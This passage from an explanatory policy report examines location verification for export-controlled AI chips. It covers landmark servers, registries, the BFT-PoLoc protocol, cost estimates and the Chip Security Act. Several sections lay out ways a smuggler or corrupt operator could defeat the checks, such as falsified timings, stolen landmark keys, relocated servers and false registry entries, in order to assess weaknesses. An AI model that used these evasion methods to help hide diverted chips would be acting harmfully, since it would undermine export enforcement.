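The tests also timed the server rather than the GPU. In the B200 test, the timed replies came from an open network port on the server. Alpay and Alpay take a separate fingerprint of the GPU's hardware and include both results in one certificate, arguing that this prevents an owner from relaying the challenge through a machine in a permitted country. But a server near the claimed site could answer the timing signals itself and pass the fingerprint program to a GPU elsewhere. To prevent this, the verifier would have to time the fingerprint program, which brings back the problem of subtracting the time taken by a long computation.

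Nvidia has gone further towards routine use with an optional tool that times communication with servers the company runs, as described in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. A company official said the tool would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can. If it gives an estimate, as those services do, rather than a strict bound, the delay attacks from 2010 are directly relevant to it.

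In November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where each GPU is. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and its records feed into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Customers who install a tracking tool voluntarily have little reason to falsify its records. Making the tool compulsory changes the likely adversary, because it will also cover any company that has something to hide.

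In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia's own software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is a fairer description of timing when the owner controls the chip, leases a private line and wants to fake the chip's location.

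## Landmark servers, registries and the organisations that run them

Every location check depends on computers, records and people outside the chip, and a smuggler who corrupts one of them doesn't have to tamper with the chip or its device key. If the landmark server reports a false time, for example, the owner doesn't need a private line.

### From the landmark to the investigator

Suppose the Japanese company in the Osaka example has secretly sent its chip to Shanghai. The landmark in Osaka sends a challenge, and the signed reply comes back after about 48.5 milliseconds. The landmark passes this time to a reporting server, which collects results from all the landmarks and works out where the chip could be. The reporting server then looks up the chip's declared location in the registry, which is Tokyo, and sends an alert. An investigator at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides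 whether to question the company, arrange a visit or do nothing.

| Point in the chain | How a dishonest party could hide the chip | How it could cast suspicion on an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark server | Report 9 milliseconds instead of 48.5 | Report a longer time than it measured |
| Reporting server | Change the result or drop the alert | Send an alert about a chip that passed |
| Registry | Record the chip as scrapped, so that nobody expects a reply | Delete the record of a lawful resale |
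| Investigator | Ignore the alert, or warn the owner before a visit | Pursue one company and overlook its competitor |

Signatures protect some of this chain. If each landmark signs its measurements, the reporting server can't alter them, and if the landmarks also number them, an auditor can notice when some are missing. But a landmark's signature proves only who reported a time, not that the time is accurate. The chip's signature doesn't prove this either, because the chip signs the challenge and the landmark alone records how long the reply took.

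Accidental clock errors hardly matter. A clock that is off by 50 parts per million, which is poor for a server, would measure a 10-millisecond round trip with an error of half a microsecond, or about 50 metres. For the chip in Shanghai to pass, a landmark's clock would have to run at about a fifth of its proper speed, which is far too slow to be mistaken for ordinary drift.

The registry is probably the easiest place to cheat, because a false entry requires no technical attack. A clerk could make one for a bribe, or the owner could file a false report. A follow-up design from IAPS would require owners to report resales and decommissioning, so that a chip cannot leave the system unnoticed. Somebody would still have to confirm that a chip reported as scrapped had been destroyed.

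Investigators can be deceived as well as bribed. IAPS warns in its 2026 guide that an owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to fake the video. On-site visits are harder to fake but take so much labour that IAPS would reserve them for high-risk exports.

### How many landmarks an attacker needs

In its 2024 location paper, IAPS cites a 2021 finding by Jiang and colleagues that an attacker controlling a third of the landmarks could shift an estimated location by about 700 km. That would cover the roughly 600 km from Qingdao in China to Seoul, but not the roughly 1,760 km from Shanghai to Tokyo. IAPS adds that controlling landmarks may be a more reliable way to fake a location than delaying replies, because the attacker does not have to account for congestion or route changes.

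A check on one chip may use only the landmarks in its region. If six of the 36 landmarks take part, an attacker would have to break into two servers to compromise a third of them, compared with 12 for a third of the full set.

The strict distance bound is more vulnerable to a compromised landmark, even though it resists a dishonest owner better. Because one quick reply is enough to rule out China, an attacker who controls just the Osaka server can make the chip in Shanghai appear to be outside China. The honest landmarks would all record slow replies, but an honest owner with a bad connection could produce the same pattern. A regulator could stop an attacker who controls only one landmark by requiring two under separate control to rule out China independently, but this would cause more false alarms and require more servers.

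### Close enough to measure, close enough to attack

A nearby landmark narrows a chip's possible location to a smaller circle, but it may also be within what IAPS calls "striking distance" of the adversary. In its example, a landmark server in China would improve location estimates there, but Chinese agents could physically reach it and read secrets from its memory, which they could not do to a server in Nevada. IAPS suggests treating it as an open question whether sufficiently secure servers could solve the problem.

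An export check mostly avoids this version of the dilemma, because the landmarks it needs are near the permitted data centres, in places like Osaka, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur.

The nearest building with good network connections for a landmark server may belong to the company under suspicion. IAPS recommends installing landmarks in data centres to cut delays, and its follow-up design would rent them from cloud providers, some of which buy export-controlled chips by the thousand. A regulator would need to ensure that no company hosts the landmark that checks its own chips, which may be difficult in a small country with two or three large data centres.

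The follow-up design also suggests running the landmark's software in a secure enclave that can attest to which software is running. This would reveal many software attacks, but current enclaves do not reliably withstand people with physical access, as the attacks on attestation keys showed. An enclave also cannot detect its own location. If someone moved the Osaka server to Shanghai, it would still run the approved software, time a nearby chip accurately and report that the chip was very close to Osaka.

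The landmarks therefore need location checks of their own. They can time signals to one another, and a server that has moved will usually produce times that do not fit its declared position. Such mistakes already happen without an attacker, as the discarded measurement in Alpay and Alpay's B200 test showed.

### When the chip checks its own location

In some designs, the chip itself times a landmark's reply and determines whether it may run. The chip must therefore verify the landmark's identity. Otherwise, an owner in Shanghai could put an ordinary computer beside the chip and have the computer answer as the Osaka landmark. Its reply would arrive almost at once, and the chip would calculate that it was in Japan.

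The usual remedy is mutual authentication, in which each side proves its identity to the other. The landmark signs its reply with its key, and the chip checks the signature against a list of approved landmarks. In 2024, IAPS left open whether authentication should be mutual or one-way. The follow-up design uses mutual authentication, with certificates that the manufacturer installs in the chip.

Someone who copies the key of a landmark in Osaka, for example, can set up a server that passes for it anywhere, beside any number of chips. A stolen key is less useful if the landmark does the timing, because the false results still have to reach the reporting server, whose operator may notice two servers using one identity. If the chip decides alone, nobody receives that evidence.

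Cancelling the stolen key is also difficult, because the notice has to reach the chip over a network that the owner controls. The landmark's certificates could instead expire every few days, so that a stolen key would soon become useless. But the chip needs a trustworthy clock to tell when a certificate has expired, and the owner may be able to slow that clock down. For export checks, it seems much safer to have the servers do the timing and decide the result.

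According to the follow-up design, most GPUs cannot run the location protocol themselves, so the main processor of the server that holds the GPU runs it for them. This processor should only relay messages that the GPU has signed. If it can obtain the GPU's credentials, it can answer in the GPU's place after the GPU has been moved.

### BFT-PoLoc and dishonest servers

A system could assume that some landmarks give false information, instead of trying to make every landmark trustworthy. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system, designed at the company Witness Chain. It is intended for blockchains, where strangers earn rewards for running computers in particular places and so have a reason to lie about where those computers are. "BFT" is a play on Byzantine fault tolerance, a system's ability to work even if some participants misbehave in any way they like.

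The servers first time signals to one another to estimate how far a signal might have travelled for each length of delay. Dishonest servers could distort these estimates by exaggerating the distances between them, so the protocol discards the measurements with the highest ratio of distance to delay. In a simplified model of network delays, the conversion from delay to distance stays about 95 percent accurate when most servers are honest. This figure is not the share of devices that the protocol locates correctly.

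Next, several servers time the device whose location is in question. For every compass direction, each server works out how far the device could be from its claimed location. If the server is *c* km from the claimed location and its timing puts the device at most *d* km from the server, the limit is:

**R = √(d² − c² sin²α) − c cos α**

Here α is the angle between the direction in question and the line from the server through the claimed location. For example, suppose a chip's claimed location is Tokyo, 400 km from a server in Osaka, and the server's measurements put the chip within 933 km of the server. The chip could then be up to 533 km from Tokyo in the direction directly away from Osaka, and up to 1,333 km from Tokyo in the direction of Osaka and beyond.

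If every server were honest, the smallest limit in each direction would be the best one. But a dishonest server can report a falsely small limit to help a cheat, so the protocol from Sheng and colleagues ignores as many of the smallest limits as there might be dishonest servers. If up to three of ten servers may be lying, it ignores the three smallest limits and uses the fourth, which is always at least as large as the limit from some honest server. The protocol does this for every direction and reports the largest result as the uncertainty.

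This rule is clever, but if only one landmark is near Tokyo, the protocol will discard the only useful measurement. To tolerate three dishonest servers without losing precision, it needs at least four well-placed servers, where one honest server would have been enough.

In tests with 450 servers, more than ten times as many as IAPS had in mind, the uncertainty was below 100 km for about 45 percent of honest devices and below 1,000 km for about 95 percent. Results like these are enough to tell Canada from South Africa, but often not South Korea from China.

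The guarantee also assumes that the dishonest servers are scattered at random, but an intelligence service would choose its targets. If 20 of the 450 servers take part in checks on Tokyo and an attacker takes over 12 of them, the attacker controls less than 3 percent of the network but 60 percent of the servers used for those checks. Renting many servers from one cloud company creates a similar weakness, since one dishonest administrator might compromise them all.

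Sheng and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a signature, so the protocol does not protect against someone who has copied a chip's key. It also discards the fastest connections during calibration, so an owner with an unusually fast private line may be able to make a chip appear closer than it is. IAPS's follow-up design relies on this protocol to calibrate its landmarks and to keep working if some of them are taken over, so it inherits these limits.

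The protocol's output includes the signed measurements, so outsiders can repeat the calculation instead of trusting a reporting server. This would be useful even in a network run by a government. But publishing the measurements for AI chips would let anyone locate the chips, so a regulator would probably have to restrict the data to a few independent auditors.

### Registries and chips that change hands

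Without a registry, a smuggler only has to make a chip in China appear to be somewhere else. A registry makes this harder by tying each chip to one expected place. According to IAPS, the smuggler then has to either buy chips with registered locations close to where they will really be or fake a location over a long distance.

But smugglers often begin with a truthful registry entry. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025), the IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald describes shell companies that import GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. The registry would correctly show who bought the chips and where they first went, but the company would be gone by the time an investigator tried to question it.

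CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS require notification of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled chips. This would keep honest owners' entries up to date and give prosecutors a clear offence to charge when someone failed to report a sale. Smugglers would not file notices, and honest but careless resellers might forget to. In a register of a million chips, a 1 percent error rate would produce 10,000 mismatches for investigators to sort through.

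Chips that never reply are the hardest to interpret, because they may be in Shanghai, in a warehouse, behind a firewall or broken. According to the follow-up design, ordinary firewalls block the signals that a location check needs, so owners would have to change their network settings and keep them changed. Under that design, chips that fail to report might be throttled, but only after thorough testing. Without a deadline for the first reply and a penalty for missing it, a smuggler's best plan would be to leave the location check unanswered rather than spoof a reply.

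### What the $1 million budget buys

In 2024, IAPS estimated that landmarks would cost less than $1 million for several years. This assumes several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. IAPS calls these figures "extremely tentative".

At the upper prices, 36 landmarks would cost 36 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500), or $810,000, over three years. At the lower prices, they would cost $270,000. Both totals are under $1 million, though the upper one leaves little room. At the upper prices, a fourth year would bring the total to $1.04 million, and 45 landmarks would cost more than $1 million within three years.

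The unit costs cover servers, data-centre fees and maintenance. After the $810,000 for landmarks, about $63,000 a year remains for everything else, which would not pay for one experienced security engineer in the United States. Yet the same paper recommends hardened servers, locked racks and protection against malware, and someone has to monitor these for failures. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees. At an illustrative $150,000 a year each, they would cost $2.25 million over three years, nearly three times as much as the landmarks. The operator would also need independent audits, attempted break-ins by hired testers, secure storage for the landmarks' keys, and a way to replace those keys when one leaks or an employee leaves. The registry and the investigators would be additional costs.

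IAPS's follow-up design suggests that a network-security company with an existing night shift could do some of this more cheaply, but a few million dollars is more realistic for a system that has to withstand an intelligence service. Transformer reports a later and much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It also says that a demonstration with H100 chips used rented Google servers, which would save money but make Google a trusted party.

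These sums are all small compared with the smuggling trade they are meant to expose. At $30,000 per chip, $12.5 million would buy about 420 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China. The low budget is a problem mainly because keeping to it would force an operator to spend less on security.

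### CSET's study and the certified operator

CSET's September 2026 study examines whether location verification would be worth having, and assesses each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, told Tavenner that they had reviewed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Only physical inspections and reply-time checks, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

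To compare the two remaining methods, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than location checks in any scenario. This is strong evidence about relative cost, but it doesn't cover any type of attack the model leaves out. CSET still wants inspections as a supplement, because a failed location check is only a lead that someone has to follow up.

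CSET describes the cost of a ping-based system as "feasible but non-trivial", a more guarded judgement than IAPS's. Feldgoise says location checks could deter some smuggling by raising smugglers' costs, but that nobody can know how much. He doesn't expect any method to stop smuggling completely, and sees the aim as disrupting the large rings. Success will be hard to measure because researchers do not know whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling goes undetected. If BIS found twice as many diverted chips one year, that could mean better enforcement or more smuggling.

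CSET recommends letting each responsible company choose its own method at first, while the industry tests the options. BIS could later require whichever worked best. CSET also wants a single body to keep track of each chip. Without one, each buyer in a long chain could blame the next. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could take on this role.

CSET's case for having a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers is sound. Nvidia would have a conflict of interest, since it would have sold any diverted chip it found, and a cloud company would be checking itself or its competitors. But a single outside operator would control most of the chain in the table above. It could report a false time and then suppress the alert, and no other party would have a record to contradict it.

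BIS would be the natural body to check the operator, but it may not have the staff. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (2026) calls the bureau "chronically understaffed and under-resourced". GeoComply has an interest in making this claim because it sells location verification and could profit from a mandate, but Transformer describes the bureau's resources similarly. If BIS depends on a contractor because it lacks the staff to do the work, it will also be badly placed to inspect that contractor.

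Certification alone offers little protection. DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of website certificates, passed outside audits before intruders broke into its systems in 2011 and issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used one to intercept the Gmail traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but kept it quiet, and the public learned of it only at the end of August. Browser makers then began to require public logs of certificates, so that others could spot a false one without relying on the issuer to disclose it.

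A regulator could borrow that idea by having every landmark send signed copies of its measurements to a second organisation. It could also test the operator with decoys, chips that officials secretly placed somewhere other than the registered location. If the operator hid one failed check in ten at random, 20 decoys would have an 88 percent chance of exposing it. They would be much less likely to expose an operator that protected only one customer, unless some of the decoys appeared to belong to that customer.

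All of these schemes require some human involvement. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to have employees accompany a production run from the factory to its destination and account for every sealed crate, which was expensive and open to abuse. A server network needs far fewer people, but each of them can falsify far more records than one of those employees could.

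The four-step scale gives the following grades to IAPS's two designs.

| Dependency | IAPS's 2024 paper | IAPS's follow-up design |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark keys | Named | Assumed |
| Landmark clocks | Assumed | Named |
| Reporting servers | Assumed | Absent |
| Registry entries | Assumed | Named |
| Operators | Named | Assumed |
| Chips that never reply | Named | Named |

The 2024 paper would be rated "analysed" for the takeover of landmarks, the failure it examines most closely. It mentions a central server that might coordinate the results, but does not consider an attack on it. In the follow-up design, the landmarks exchange signed results among themselves, which explains the "absent" rating, although somebody would still have to send the alert. The 2024 paper treats operators more carefully than the follow-up does. It raises the questions of who should be responsible for verification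 and what oversight would prevent misuse, while the follow-up only notes that security companies could support the network.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may settle some of these questions soon. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a companion bill in the House. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add the act to the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee first signalled support for the measures on 3 December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, because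 House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, the final text was unpublished and the act was not yet law.

The Chip Security Act would leave the choice of method to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Newsroom America lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals.

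Some of these options would fail CSET's test. CSET found inventory tools insufficiently secure, and a company's own statement about its chips is only as reliable as the company. If the department accepted the weakest option, a smuggler could comply just by filing paperwork. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. An owner who knew the date of an audit could borrow chips to fill the empty racks, but inspectors could detect this by checking each chip's device key against the registry.

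The Semiconductor Industry Association has opposed the act from early on. In July 2025, according to Transformer, it and the trade group TechNet wrote to the House committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. They warned that the measures could cost too much and still fail. At the time, the bill gave companies 180 days to comply, which critics thought unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. That objection is weaker for firmware changes, and the later one-year deadline partly addresses it.

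Other critics worry about the effect on customers. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argued that chip tracking was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. Transformer describes the fear that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers such as Huawei if American chips come with tracking. The Chinese government's reaction to the H20 suggests this commercial risk is real, though Huawei's chips were still well behind Nvidia's in 2025.

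Supporters think the risk of doing nothing is greater. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, complains that Americans "have no idea" where their most strategically important chips go. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies to the industry that the act requires no particular technology and that on-site audits would work for data centres with no outside connection. It adds that location software could not read the computations on a chip, unlike Clipper, which was designed to expose private conversations.

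According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, companies would control the whole verification process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. This may reassure foreign customers who fear American surveillance, but it lets the seller decide when a suspected diversion counts as confirmed. CSET recommended an independent operator to avoid that conflict of interest. The original bill seems to have set a lower threshold, since CSIS says it required exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Several failed location checks would arguably be credible evidence long before anyone had confirmed where the chip was.

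Nvidia's private position appears more relaxed than its trade association's. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had answered technical questions about the act with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. One supporter's memory of a conversation is limited evidence, but it fits with the tracking software Nvidia already sells. Nvidia's public account of smuggling has also changed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, but Faisal reports that he acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

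Foster also said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring advanced GPUs to have a verified licence before they could connect.
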